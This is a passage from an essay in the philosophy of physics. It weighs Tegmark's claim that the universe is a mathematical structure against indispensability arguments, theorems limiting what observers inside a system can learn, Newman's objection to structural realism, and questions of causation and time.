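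Tegmark also uses the claim to predict that physicists will find further mathematical regularities in nature. After Galileo, physicists found mathematical order in the motions of the planets and the properties of atoms. After Wigner's essay, they found more in the standard model of particle physics and in the early universe. Tegmark knows of "no other compelling explanation" for the trend.

Visser replies that "just about any random philosophy of physics" would predict further regularities. Even physicists who follow the motto "shut up and calculate", and take no position on what their equations mean, would hardly be surprised to find more. So further regularities are as probable on the strong description claim as on the identity claim. The order in the standard model may favour both of these over the modest description claim, but it does so by the same factor.

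Visser also has his own explanation of Wigner's puzzle, which is that mathematicians work most on the mathematics that scientists find useful, and scientists make the most progress where the mathematics is well developed. Calculus developed alongside physics from 1666 onwards, and physicists relied on it for almost two centuries before mathematicians made it rigorous. Discrete mathematics has had less direct use in physics but more in computer science.

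This explains why the tools fit the jobs people chose for them, but not why Newton's law turned out to be so much more accurate than the data behind it. It also has trouble explaining mathematics that was developed before physicists needed it. Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces in the 1850s, and Einstein needed it about sixty years later. Visser allows that mathematics and physics can be out of step by decades or even centuries, but physicists' needs can't have shaped mathematics that came before those needs arose. Aaronson thinks the laws didn't have to be simple and elegant, or to keep using structures, such as complex numbers and curved spaces, that mathematicians find important for their own reasons.

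Even if Wigner's puzzle needs a deeper explanation than Visser's, the identity claim alone doesn't provide it, because most structures are not elegant. Of the 3,330 structures that consist of a binary operation on three elements, just one is a group. Most of the others have tables with no notable pattern, and a world could be one of those. To explain the success of physics, we need the further claim that our universe has a simple structure, or one whose parts simple structures approximate well. A believer in the description claim can give the same explanation.

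Aaronson also complains that Tegmark seems able to count any outcome as support. Elegant laws would show the mathematical character of the universe, and arbitrary laws are what we should expect if all structures exist and we live in a random one that permits life. But an observation can support a hypothesis only if failing to observe it would have counted against the hypothesis. For example, if elegant laws have a probability of 0.7 on some hypothesis and 0.5 on its rival, inelegant laws have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.5, so finding them would count against the hypothesis. Tegmark could answer that elegance supports the claim that the universe is a mathematical structure, while arbitrariness supports the claim that all such structures exist. However, he thinks the first claim leads to the second, so he needs a single probability for elegant laws if both are true.

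A more technical attempt to support Tegmark came from two mathematicians and a philosopher, Bernal, Sánchez and Soler Gil (2008), in *Physics from scratch*. They begin with a four-dimensional space and, at each point, a collection of permitted coordinate systems, in which one coordinate is set apart from the other three. They then require the permitted systems to treat one another symmetrically. In physical terms, if two observers carry clocks, each must find the other's clock running at the same rate relative to her own. Only four kinds of geometry satisfy the requirement:

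- the geometry of general relativity
- a generalisation of Newton's space and time
- a counterpart of the Newtonian case that classical physics has never used
- a geometry in which time is like another direction of space

Bernal and colleagues say that the result reinforces Tegmark's hypothesis, because familiar physics emerges from a bare structure and a symmetry. The result does suggest that the geometries of Newton and Einstein are less arbitrary than they look. But it is a theorem about which geometries are symmetrical, and it holds whether spacetime is a geometry or merely has one. They also express doubts about the hypothesis, partly because it is unclear whether it can be falsified.

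### Whether physics confirms that numbers exist

An indirect test might still be possible. The universe could not be a mathematical object if there were no such objects, so evidence about whether numbers and sets exist could bear on the identity claim. Many philosophers believe that physics provides such evidence. Paseau and Baker write in *Indispensability* that "if you believe science, you had better believe mathematics". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indispensability Arguments in the Philosophy of Mathematics* credits the argument to Willard Van Orman Quine and Hilary Putnam and states it in two premises.

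1. We ought to believe in all and only the entities that are indispensable to our best scientific theories.
2. Mathematical entities are indispensable to our best scientific theories.

Therefore we ought to believe in mathematical entities.

An entity is "indispensable" here if scientists cannot remove it and still have an attractive theory. The definition requires an attractive theory because logicians have a general method for removing any unwanted entity, but the result may be hopelessly unwieldy. The word "all" in the first premise depends on confirmational holism, the view that evidence confirms a theory as a whole. On this view, a measurement that supports general relativity also supports the mathematics in it.

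Penelope Maddy objects that scientists don't treat their theories this way. They often analyse waves as if the water were infinitely deep, for instance, and no success with the calculation would convince them that it is. Elliott Sober's objection is closer to the likelihood argument. He argues that evidence supports a hypothesis against its competitors, and that competing scientific theories all share the same core of mathematics. Astronomers used the 1919 eclipse, for example, to compare two predictions for the bending of starlight. The result favoured Einstein's figure over the Newtonian one but could not favour arithmetic, because both predictions relied on it. General relativity also abandoned Euclid's geometry as a description of space, yet Euclid's theorems remained valid as mathematics.

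Defenders of the argument have since looked for cases where mathematics explains a physical fact. Some North American cicadas emerge every 13 or 17 years. A predator with a four-year cycle would meet 12-year cicadas every 12 years, but 13-year cicadas only every 52, because 13 is prime. Baker argues that number theory is indispensable to this explanation. A sceptic can accept the explanation but doubt that it requires numbers to exist as objects. The cicadas are protected because nobody can divide 13 years into several equal stretches of two or more whole years each, and this seems to be a fact about years rather than about numbers.

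Hartry Field tried to generalise this kind of reply in *Science Without Numbers* (1980). He argued that mathematics can be useful without being true, provided that it is conservative. Boyce, in *Mathematical Application and the No Confirmation Thesis*, gives a precise statement. Let N be any body of non-mathematical statements, M a mathematical theory and A a further non-mathematical statement. M is conservative if

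whenever A follows from N and M together, A already follows from N alone.

If a bowl contains exactly two apples, exactly three pears and nothing else, you can use 2 + 3 = 5 to conclude that it contains exactly five pieces of fruit. You could also reach the same conclusion by logic alone, by giving each piece a name and noting that no apple is a pear. The arithmetic is quicker, but every fact about the bowl that you can learn with it, you could also learn without it.

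Field proved that a standard set theory is conservative under two conditions. The set theory must allow sets whose members are ordinary things such as apples, so that it can apply to them. And the statements in N must leave open whether mathematical objects exist, since "there are no sets" would contradict set theory. To show that science could be done without mathematics, Field also needed physical theories that don't mention numbers. He produced one for a large part of Newton's theory of gravity by replacing numerical distances with comparisons, such as whether one point lies between two others. This is far from rewriting all of modern physics.

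The main objection to Field uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem. *Geometry, arithmetic and nominalism* (Ketland 1999) explains that Field models the integers inside his geometry. An endless row of evenly spaced points would be enough. Gödel showed that a consistent theory with this much arithmetic, and with axioms that can be listed by a mechanical rule, cannot prove every true sentence about numbers. In Field's theory, the unproved sentence is about points. Set theory can prove it, so adding mathematics does yield a new conclusion about the concrete world. According to *conservative extensions of nominalistic theories*, a message to a mailing list for logicians, Stewart Shapiro developed the objection in 1983, and Field had raised the point himself.

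A defender of Field can reply that the sentence already followed from the theory, because it is true in every world where the theory is true, and that mathematics only helped us to see this. This reply needs a notion of consequence that goes beyond step-by-step proof, and critics suspect that this notion relies on set theory after all. But their objection hardly helps anyone who hopes to test mathematics by experiment. A Gödel sentence is the claim that no number has a certain property, and the original theory already proves this for each number separately. Set theory adds only the generalisation to all numbers, so there is no particular case in which an experimenter could look for a different result.

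Boyce builds on Field's result to show that pure mathematics never gains support from observation. He assumes that a statement gains support only if it gives us something new to expect, and that a mathematical statement can do this only by having new non-mathematical consequences. Any mathematics that gained support would therefore have to yield a non-mathematical conclusion that didn't follow from our other information, and conservativeness rules this out. The proof is valid, so a critic has to reject an assumption. The one about consequences is the most open to doubt, because hypotheses often lead us to expect things they don't logically imply. If you suspect there is a mouse in the cupboard, you expect droppings, though a mouse might leave none. Boyce discusses this example, but he thinks mathematics creates new expectations only through what it implies.

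Field and Boyce separate mathematical statements from statements about the physical world by their vocabulary, not by what the world is made of. A follower of Tegmark may object that the identity claim abolishes this distinction, but adding set theory to a full account of apples, magnets and clocks gives no new predictions about them, even if apples are ultimately patterns in a structure. If physics did confirm that numbers exist, many believers in the description claim could accept this, because they already think that numbers exist alongside the physical world.

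### Simplicity, language and facts

When the likelihood ratio is always 1, no observation changes people's odds. They may still have reasons for their starting odds, and the most popular is simplicity, since Tegmark's identity claim doesn't need a layer of stuff beneath the structure. His view has one kind of thing, which is fewer than a view with both physical things and separate mathematical objects, but no fewer than Field's view that there are no mathematical objects, which leaves only physical things.

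It is also unclear why simplicity should be a guide to truth here. Sober suggests in *Parsimony* that the reason for preferring simpler hypotheses may vary from one problem to another. Biologists who reconstruct family trees of species often prefer the tree that requires the fewest evolutionary changes. This makes sense if such changes are rare, because a tree with fewer changes then makes the observed species more probable. Scientists who fit curves to data avoid overcomplicated curves because they follow the noise and predict new data badly. Both reasons depend on the hypotheses leading us to expect different things. The identity and description claims don't differ in this way, so anyone who appeals to simplicity needs another kind of reason.

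Other considerations can also outweigh simplicity. Himelright, in *Reassessing the Explanatory Indispensability Argument*, imagines a couple who wake to find their whole street wet. Rain is a much simpler explanation than a truck with a giant sprinkler. But their security footage shows the truck, so the wet street no longer gives them any reason to believe it rained. Himelright argues that, in the same way, a complicated theory without mathematical objects can be more probable than a simple theory with them if it follows from principles we already have good reason to accept. Someone with independent reasons to think charge is more than a pattern of relations could make the same reply to Tegmark.

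In *Empiricism, semantics, and ontology* (1950), Rudolf Carnap argued that questions like this one are not about facts. To talk about numbers, we first adopt a language with rules for using number words. Within that language, "is there a prime number greater than a hundred?" has a definite answer, which we find by logic. Carnap called this an internal question. Philosophers who ask whether numbers really exist are asking about the whole system of numbers before anyone adopts the language. Carnap called this an external question. He thought nobody had given it a clear meaning, and suspected that it was a "pseudo-question". Only the practical question of whether to use the language remains. A language's efficiency is a good reason to adopt it, but Carnap insisted that it is not evidence that the things the language describes are real.

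If Carnap is right, the success of mathematics in physics is a reason to keep doing physics mathematically, but it has no bearing on what the universe is. Unlike his own examples, the claim that the universe is a mathematical structure joins the language of things to the language of structures. Gottlob Frege, a founder of modern logic, asked what rules out Julius Caesar's being a number. The ordinary rules for numbers don't cover Caesar, so we would have to add a rule. On Carnap's approach, we could likewise adopt rules that let us call the universe a structure, or rules that make doing so ungrammatical, and observation would support neither choice.

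Most philosophers came to think that Quine had refuted Carnap's distinction. Quine saw no sharp line between choosing a language and accepting a theory. Physicists believe in electrons because theories with electrons work well, and he saw no reason why the same kind of success shouldn't count as evidence for numbers. Bird (2003), in *Carnap's internal and external questions*, argues that Quine's criticisms leave Carnap's central points untouched. Even if Quine is right, his argument helps little with the identity claim. Physicists would have found it much harder to do without electrons, but a theory on which the universe is a structure works exactly as well as one on which it only has that structure.

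Mark Balaguer also concluded that there is no fact of the matter about whether mathematical objects exist, but for different reasons. He developed the strongest version he could of each side. One is full-blooded platonism, which holds that every mathematical object that could exist does exist. The other is fictionalism, which holds that there are no such objects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fictionalism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* traces fictionalism to Field. Full-blooded platonism resembles Tegmark's ensemble claim, except that Balaguer's mathematical objects are not physical and affect nothing. He found that each view could be defended against every objection to it, and that we have no way of choosing between them.

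If no observation could tell the two hypotheses apart, that alone would show only that we can't know which is true. Caesar had a definite number of hairs on his head when he died, though nobody will ever know how many. Balaguer goes further. He argues that we understand what it would take for Caesar to have had a certain number of hairs, but have no idea what a world would have to be like for objects outside space and time to exist in it, and that nothing in the way we use the words settles which possible worlds would count. Whether the same reasoning applies to the universe and its structure depends on whether we understand what it would be for the universe to have something beyond its structure. Butterfield thinks we do, since we understand what it is for a particle to have a charge. Tegmark would answer that everything we understand about charge concerns how charged things relate to one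 another.

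## Proved limits on what an observer inside a system can learn

The argument from equal likelihoods relies on the observer being part of the structure she studies. Since the 1950s, mathematicians and physicists have proved several theorems about such observers, some of which seem as if they might answer our question. For example, no observer can distinguish all possible states of a system that contains her. Most of the proofs are short, and their details show what kind of ignorance they establish.

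### Experiments on a sealed machine

In 1956 the American mathematician Edward Moore asked what someone could learn about a sealed machine by pressing its buttons and watching its output. His main example, which Calude and Calude (2002) describe in *Automata*, has four internal states, two buttons labelled 0 and 1, and an output we can picture as a lamp.

| State | Lamp | Next state after button 0 | Next state after button 1 |
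|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | off | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | off | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | on | 2 | 2 |

The experimenter has this table, but she doesn't know which state the machine was in when she received it. If the lamp is on, the machine was in state 4. If the lamp is off, the machine was in state 1, 2 or 3, and she has to press a button to learn more.

Button 0 turns the lamp on if the machine was in state 1 or 3 and leaves it off if it was in state 2. But states 1 and 3 both lead to state 4, so nothing the observer does afterwards will show which of them the machine started in. Button 1 turns the lamp on only if the machine was in state 3, but it sends states 1 and 2 to the same state, so the observer can't tell those two apart afterwards. For any two states, some experiment distinguishes them, but no single experiment distinguishes them all, because it has to begin with one of the two buttons.

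After one press the experimenter knows the machine's present state exactly, but she can't work out which state it started in. If she had two copies of the machine in the same state, she could press 0 on one and 1 on the other, and work out their starting state from the two lamps together.

Calude and Calude compare the machine to an electron, since an experiment that reveals an electron's position disturbs its velocity. They also point out that the comparison fails because someone could unscrew the machine and see which state it was in. A theorem by Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker rules out the corresponding picture of quantum particles, in which every measurement reveals a value that was already there and doesn't depend on what else the physicist measures with it.

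Moore also considered an experimenter who has no table. He proved that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, even one that uses many copies, some other machine would have given the same results. Suppose a machine's lamp has alternated between on and off for a thousand presses. The machine may have two states, or it may have more than a thousand and stop alternating at press 1,001. *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (Fields, 2012) explains that observations can put a lower bound on the number of states a system has, but never an upper bound.

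Fields stresses that this undermines only the assumption that a model is complete, not ordinary experimental science. Physicists might write down a structure that fits every measurement ever made, but they could not prove from those measurements that it was the whole structure of the universe. Opening a device to look inside doesn't remove the problem because, as Fields (2016) notes in *Building the Observer into the System*, its components are themselves boxes with unknown contents. Observers also have limited energy, and recording one bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so their records are always finite.

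However, Moore's rival machines, unlike the identity and description claims, lead us to expect different observations. The two-state machine and the one that sticks differ at press 1,001, so the result of that press has a likelihood ratio other than 1. Moore's theorem shows that there will always be more rivals to exclude, but each of them is testable.

### Observers inside a computation

Moore's experimenter stands outside her machine, but the physicist Karl Svozil studies "intrinsic" observers, who are part of the system they investigate. His *Computational universes* uses an even simpler machine, with three states and three buttons. Button 1 tests whether the machine is in state 1. It outputs 1 if so and 0 if not, then puts the machine into state 1 in either case. Buttons 2 and 3 do the same for their own states. If you press button 1 and get a 0, you know that the machine was in state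 2 or 3, but you can no longer find out which, because it is now in state 1. The questions you can ask about this machine have the same logical pattern as questions about an electron's spin along three different directions.

An experimenter with a supply of identical machines could discard each one after use and start again with another. Svozil argues that observers inside a universe generally can't do this, partly because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. If the laws were reversible, an observer could run her experiment backwards to restore the original state, but this would erase everything she had learned from it.

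Any universal computer can simulate small machines like these, and Svozil concludes that such trade-offs are "a generic and robust property of all computational universes". But a universal computer can also simulate machines whose state an observer can learn by pressing a single button. The conclusion is therefore true only in the weak sense that every such universe can contain objects subject to the trade-off, and its basic constituents needn't be among them.

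Intrinsic observers may also disagree with an outsider about time. In *Time generated by intrinsic observers*, Svozil considers a row of cells that a fixed rule updates step by step, with signals that travel one cell per step. The observers synchronise their clocks as Einstein proposed, by bouncing a signal off a distant mirror and assuming it takes equally long in each direction. Suppose the mirror is four cells ahead of the observers, and both move forward along the row at one cell every three steps. The signal takes 6 steps to reach the mirror and 3 to return. The outsider would put the reflection at step 6, but the observers put it halfway through the round trip, at step 4.5. With a few further assumptions, the equations that convert the outsider's coordinates into the observers' are those of special relativity.

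The programmer can see that the observers are moving relative to the cells, but the observers can't tell this from their clocks. This resembles Newton's absolute space, except that here who is moving is clearly a fact about the program. Svozil doesn't prove that the observers could never discover their motion, since other processes in the row of cells need not obey relativity.

### Measuring a system that includes the observer

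The narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel *Tristram Shandy* writes his autobiography more slowly than he lives it, so he falls further behind every year. Svozil recounts in *Physical Unknowables* that the philosopher Karl Popper discussed this problem in 1950 while exploring what self-reference might mean for physics. A faster writer could avoid the problem, but Thomas Breuer, a philosopher of physics, proved a limit that speed cannot remove in *The impossibility of accurate state self-measurements* (1995).

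Imagine a world of three switches, two of which make up the observer. The world has eight states and the observer has four. Each of the observer's states occurs in two states of the world, one with the third switch up and one with it down. Whatever the observer knows must be present in her own state, so she can't tell these two apart. *Irreversibility, Information and Randomness in Quantum Measurements* (2012) gives the general form. Let s and s′ be two states of the whole system, and let R(s) be the state of the observer's part when the whole is in s. Then

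if R(s) = R(s′), the observer cannot distinguish s from s′.

The observer could copy the third switch into one of her own, but she couldn't tell from the inside whether the copy was right, because states of the world in which it is wrong look the same to her as states in which it is right. Breuer has to assume that the whole can differ in ways that make no difference to the observer's part. If the laws of nature made a wrong copy impossible, the observer's state would fix the state of the whole world and the theorem would not apply. The assumption is safe for people, who are a very small part of the universe. Extra memory doesn't help, because it belongs to the observer and so adds to the system she is trying to measure.

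Breuer's result holds for classical and quantum systems, whether their laws are deterministic or involve chance. It concerns only the present state of the whole system. Another observer could measure the first observer together with the third switch, but would have the same difficulty with any system that included himself.

Breuer (1996), in *Subjective decoherence in quantum measurements*, applies the theorem to quantum measurement. When an apparatus measures a particle that is in a combination of two states, the standard equations put the apparatus and particle together into a combination of two outcomes. A physicist outside could in principle detect interference between the outcomes. Breuer argues that the apparatus itself cannot determine whether the interference is there, so from the inside the combination may look like a single definite outcome. *Quantum measurements, Information, and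 Dual States Representations* disputes this step. Even if two situations give the observer's part the same statistical description, she may still be able to distinguish them over a series of measurements. The dispute is about which quantum states count as the same for the observer, and it does not affect the argument about the switches.

### Questions a device cannot answer

In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew all the forces in nature and where everything was. If the laws are deterministic, he wrote, nothing would be uncertain to it. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proves that such an intellect could not be part of the world it predicts.

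Let U be the set of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. Wolpert represents a device, which may include the scientist who uses it, by two functions on U. The setup function X gives how the device is prepared in each history, including the question put to it. The conclusion function Y gives its answer, which is 1 for yes and −1 for no. The device infers a quantity if, for each value the quantity can take, some setup guarantees a correct answer to "does the quantity have this value?" in every history with that setup.

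For every device there is a quantity that it cannot infer. Define Γ as the opposite of the device's own answer, so that Γ = −Y. To answer the question "is Γ equal to 1?" correctly, the device would need

Y = Γ = −Y,

which is impossible, because Y is either 1 or −1. It is like asking someone, "Will you answer no to this question?" Both yes and no are wrong.

The question doesn't have to mention the device. In a deterministic universe, all the possible noon states in which the device's screen shows "yes" evolve by midnight into a set of states, H. If the device is asked at noon to predict whether the midnight state will lie outside H, either answer will be wrong, because the state will be in H if it answers yes and outside H if it answers no. Wolpert points out that more computing time makes no difference, and that the device would fail even if somebody had programmed the right answer into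 it.

The proof doesn't rely on chaos, quantum randomness or the speed of light, and it applies to observation and memory as well as prediction. Laplace couldn't get around the limit by building a second intellect to answer the questions the first can't. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) notes that Laplace and all his helpers together count as one device, which has an unanswerable question of its own.

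Wolpert also defines "strong" devices, which can reproduce the conclusions of other devices much as a universal computer can run other computers' programs. He proves that no universe contains more than one. If there were two, we could ask the first, "Will the second say yes?" and the second, "Will the first say no?" They could not both be correct, because the first is correct only if their answers match and the second only if they differ.

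These results rule out an infallible device that can answer every question. They don't identify any fact that is hidden from everyone, since a question that one device cannot answer may be easy for another. Wolpert proves that for any quantity that can vary between histories, one can define a device that infers it. He adds that the limits often don't matter in practice, because people usually care about particular quantities, not all of them.

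### An observer made of particles

Wolpert's theorems hold whatever the laws of physics are. In *The View from Within*, Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves (2026) instead choose a particular set of laws and work out what an observer who obeys them can learn. Their world is deterministic and consists of classical particles. Each particle has an exact position and momentum, so an object made of n particles has 2n variables.

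Two choices describe an observer in this framework. The first is a "manifest variable", which specifies how much of her own physical state serves as her record. This can be nothing, half of her variables (such as the positions of her particles but not their momenta) or everything. The second is a "ready state", which specifies whether she knows nothing, half or everything about the probe before she uses it. She may want to learn the object's state before the measurement, its state afterwards, or something that is true at both times. In the last case the measurement must be repeatable, meaning that doing it again would give the same result. With three options each for the manifest variable, the ready state and what she wants to learn, there are 27 combinations.

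One interaction that these laws allow shows where the limits come from. Write q for position and p for momentum. A probe particle meets the object, and

q(probe) becomes q(probe) + q(object),

p(object) becomes p(object) − p(probe),

while the other two variables stay the same. The laws link the two changes, so the observer cannot have the first without the second. Suppose she knows that the probe starts at position 0 but doesn't know its momentum. Afterwards the probe's position equals the object's position, which she can read off. But the object's momentum has changed by an amount she doesn't know. If she had known nothing about the probe in advance, she would have learned nothing from its final position, because she couldn't tell how much of it was due to the object. If she had known the probe's position and momentum exactly, she could have measured the object's position without disturbing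 it unpredictably, and then used a second probe to find its momentum.

Gonda and colleagues prove that an observer whose record and ready state are both partial can learn at most half of the object's variables, and only some halves are possible. For a single particle, she can learn the position, the momentum or a combination such as their sum, but not two of these at once.

If she could read her own momentum and so had a complete record, she could look up the probe's momentum afterwards and calculate how much she had disturbed the object. She could then learn everything about the object's past state and, with a suitable interaction, everything about its final state. But she would still have disturbed the object, so repeating the measurement would generally give a different result. If she insists on repeatable measurements, she is again limited to half. Gonda and colleagues regard this as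 perhaps their most important result.

The table gives the most an observer can learn in each case. It leaves out the nine cases where she has no record, because she learns nothing in them.

| Known about the probe | Covered by her record | Object's past | Object's future | Repeatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Half | Half | Nothing | Nothing |
| Nothing | Everything | Everything | Nothing | Nothing |
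| Half | Half | Half | Half | Half |
| Half | Everything | Everything | Everything | Half |
| Everything | Half | Everything | Everything | Everything |
| Everything | Everything | Everything | Everything | Everything |

The past is easier to learn about than the future. An observer who knows nothing about her probe's state can still swap it with the object's state. She then has a record of the object's earlier state but knows nothing about its new one. In the fifth row, an observer who can read only half of her own state still learns everything about the object. This is possible if she is large enough, because the positions of two of her particles can record both the position and the momentum of one particle outside.

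Half of the 18 cases in the table have no limit, so being embedded in a deterministic world doesn't by itself prevent complete knowledge of another object. The limits disappear whenever the observer has perfectly known probes. Gonda and colleagues leave open why real observers should lack such probes, although they suggest that thermodynamics might explain this. They also assume that the observer knows the laws, the interaction and the possible starting states of the probe, even though none of this is in her record. Real physicists have to infer these things from finite evidence, and Moore's second theorem applies to such inferences.

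The limit of one half resembles Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which says that no quantum state allows precise predictions of both a particle's position and its momentum. The physicist Robert Spekkens had already built a toy theory on the rule that nobody can know more than half of what there is to know about a system, and it reproduced several features of quantum physics. Gonda and colleagues derive his rule, for certain observers, from how those observers interact with things. In their model, though, a particle has an exact position and momentum at every moment, much as Moore's machine is always in some state. The Kochen–Specker theorem is an obstacle to extending this picture to all of quantum theory, and Gonda and colleagues say the extension would not be straightforward.

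### Why an outside view would not be enough

In all of these models, an outsider could find out what the insider is missing by opening Moore's machine, looking at the third switch or reading off the particle's momentum. Deciding between the identity and description claims is a different problem, because even a mathematician who surveyed the universe's whole structure could not tell from it whether the universe was that structure or merely had it.

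An engineer could build Moore's machine from brass or transistors, or it could remain a table on paper. Its states and buttons are related in the same way in all three versions, so Moore's theorem about the starting state is true of each. We therefore can't learn whether a system is abstract or concrete from the fact that the theorem applies to it.

Wolpert's devices infer quantities that take at least two values across the histories in U. Whether the universe is a mathematical structure presumably doesn't vary from one allowed history to another, so it isn't such a quantity. We could enlarge U by listing every history twice, once as a bare structure and once as something concrete with that structure. A device would then have the same setup and give the same answer in both copies, so no setup could guarantee that it was right. But this follows from our assumption that the copies contain the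 same records, which the argument from equal likelihoods already makes. It doesn't depend on Wolpert's proof, which relies on a device's answers about itself.

The starting state of Moore's machine, like the metal in the urn's wall, is a fact even if nobody can now discover it. But the machine's table shows how state 1 differs from state 3, while no such table could show how a concrete universe differs from a bare structure with the same relations.

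These models also assume that whatever an observer learns must be recorded in her physical state. Gonda and colleagues list this as an assumption of their model, and Breuer's argument about the switches would fail without it. Some philosophers think that conscious experience acquaints us with something that no arrangement of switches or particles could record. If they are right, the theorems apply to an observer's records but not to everything she knows.

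## What a physical world might have that a bare structure lacks

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), the British philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that we know the qualities of our own experiences, such as the sound of a note, but only the structure of whatever causes them. If we hear notes of different pitches, their causes must form a matching series, but we can't tell what the members of that series are like. A year later, the mathematician Max Newman objected that someone who knew only the structure of the world would know almost nothing about it. If Newman was right, physical relations must have something that a mere pattern lacks, and philosophers and physicists have several ideas about what it is.

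### Newman's objection

Suppose we know that the world has the structure W, but nothing about the relation that gives it this structure. We can then say only that some relation arranges the world's members in the pattern W. *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (Newman, 1928) points out that the same is true of any collection with the right number of members.

In *Everything you always wanted to know about structural realism*, a survey of the subject, Frigg and Votsis (2011) describe a structure with three elements and one relation, which holds in three cases:

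a₁ → a₂, a₂ → a₃, a₁ → a₃

Three suitcases of different weights have this structure if an arrow means "heavier than", with arrows from the heaviest to the other two and from the middle one to the lightest. The Eiffel Tower, a teaspoon and the planet Neptune have it too, because in mathematics any set of ordered pairs counts as a relation. One such relation holds from the tower to the spoon, from the spoon to Neptune and from the tower to Neptune, and in no other case. Another arranges them in a circle, with arrows from the tower to the spoon, from the spoon to Neptune and from Neptune back to the tower. Three things form nine ordered pairs, including the pairs of each thing with itself, and a relation can include or omit each pair, so there are 2⁹ = 512 relations. Six of them have the structure of the suitcases, one for each way of ranking three things. So if you learn only that some relation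 gives a collection of things this structure, you learn only that there are three of them.

The general proof works the same way. Take any structure with a relation R and any collection with the same number of members. Pair them one to one, and write f(x) for the partner of x. Then define a new relation R′ on the collection by the rule

f(x) R′ f(y) exactly when x R y.

The collection now has the structure we started with. To say something informative, we have to name the relation. The claim that "heavier than" gives three suitcases this structure could be false, because two of them might weigh the same. But to name the relation, we have to know more about it than its pattern, and Russell had said that we don't.

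The usual repairs try to exclude relations like R. Newman considered excluding "fictitious" relations, whose only property is that they hold between the things they hold between. He showed that a real relation can always take the place of a fictitious one. Suppose we want a pattern of four things in which one is linked to each of the others and there are no other links. If we call the first thing a and the others α, β and γ, the relation "denoted by letters of different alphabets" has this pattern, and it is real, though trivial. We would have to exclude trivial relations too, which would make importance one of the basic qualities of the world, and Newman thought that absurd.

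The philosopher David Lewis held that some relations are more natural than others, so a structural claim could be limited to the more natural ones. Frigg and Votsis note that scientists' ideas about what is natural have changed, and that we may need to know more than structure to pick out the natural relations. Another repair relies on relations we can observe. We can see that a die is a cube, so we understand the claim that a molecule of sulphur hexafluoride is an octahedron, even though the molecule is too small to see with the naked eye. *Structuralism, Empiricism, and Newman's Objection* (Bueno and Meier 2019) similarly uses physical relations that people can experience, which Carnap called "founded" relations. This gives us some knowledge of hidden things, but a version of Newman's theorem still applies to any relations that we can't observe.

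Newman's own solution was that we must know directly what it is for one event to be next to another in a chain of causes. He added that if we know one thing about the world beyond its structure, it is hard to say why we couldn't know others. Russell accepted the objection in a letter to Newman. He said he had never really relied on structure alone, because he had assumed that our experiences are continuous in space and time with their causes.

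The identity claim is less vulnerable than Russell's theory. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* distinguishes between knowing that some relations or other exist, which tells us only how many things there are, and knowing which structure the relations form, which tells us a great deal. On Tegmark's hypothesis, the relations are part of the universe, and we can't choose them as we like, because different relations would make a different universe. A critic can still ask why "heavier than" belongs to physics and R doesn't. Someone who accepts the ensemble claim can answer that the structure with R also exists, and that if a structure built from such relations had inhabitants, they would regard those relations as their physics. The critic will say that physical relations have something that R lacks.

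### Fire in the equations

In *A Brief History of Time* (1988), the physicist Stephen Hawking asked what "breathes fire into the equations and makes a universe for them to describe". His question expresses a common feeling that somebody could write down the perfect laws of a universe and that universe might still not exist. Philosophers who share this feeling say a structure must also be instantiated, meaning that something must have it.

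Instantiation is difficult to explain without circularity. We could say that a structure is instantiated if some existing thing has that structure. But the dispute is partly about what counts as an existing thing. Tegmark thinks the structure itself already exists, so on his hypothesis it doesn't need to be instantiated.

Stephen Hawking asked what "breathes fire into the equations" and makes a universe for them to describe. Suppose two universes had our structure, but only one had this fire. Both would contain a Hawking asking the same question, and no observation from inside could reveal which universe had the fire. Jannes suggests a more practical mark of physical reality: it "can be kicked, and can kick back". He argues that Tegmark starts from a reality of this kind and so can't end up with an abstract one. But a kick is a relation between a foot and a stone, and the complete structure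 includes both, along with the effects of the kick. Kicking a stone may show that you aren't imagining it, but it doesn't show that the stone is more than part of a structure.

### Causation

Another candidate is causation, which Steven French proposed in response to the collapse problem. Causes seem to make their effects happen, not just stand in a pattern of directed relations to them. For example, pressing a switch makes a lamp light.

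This idea helps to explain what is wrong with relations like R. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) ask when a physical object really carries out a computation. With a clever enough encoding, we could match the states of a cooling cup of tea to the steps of almost any program. Kanai and Ma therefore require that the match also hold under other inputs and disturbances, and that the object's states make a real difference to how it behaves. The tea fails this test because stirring it won't make it do what the program would do with a different input. R fails for a similar reason, because bending the spoon changes nothing about Neptune that matters to R.

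Inhabitants can carry out tests of this kind, so they can detect causation in this sense. But the results form a pattern that a mathematical structure can include. The table for Moore's machine lists what each button does in each state, even if nobody ever presses it. A critic may object that the table doesn't make anything happen, but an experimenter who presses the button will see the same lamp light up whether or not causation is more than the pattern.

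The philosopher Roberto Unger argues that causal connections can exist only in time, whereas mathematical reasoning is timeless. Stoica replies that the equations of physics already connect earlier states with later ones, and that in general relativity the geometry of spacetime determines which events can affect which. This geometry doesn't explain why causes come before effects, but physicists usually explain the direction of time by the very low entropy of the early universe (roughly, that it was highly ordered), which is also a fact about the universe's structure.

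### The passage of time

Unger also objects that mathematics leaves out time, describing it as a view of nature "without either individual phenomena or time". The evolving laws that his co-author Smolin proposes could leave evidence. If the electric force had been slightly stronger two billion years ago, ancient rocks or the light from distant galaxies might show it, and physicists have looked for such changes. But a force whose strength varies with time is no less mathematical than a constant one. Even if the changes followed no rule, a complete list of them would be part of a mathematical structure.

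The feeling that time passes is a stronger reason for doubt. *Several Arguments Against the Mathematical Universe Hypothesis*, a pseudonymous blog post, considers a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that changes step by step by a fixed rule. The mathematical object includes all the steps at once, but we seem to live through one moment after another. The post concludes that something outside the object must make the steps real one at a time. Bernal and colleagues also think that Tegmark's hypothesis leaves our experience of "now" unexplained. They add that general relativity has the same problem, though few people claim that general relativity is all there is.

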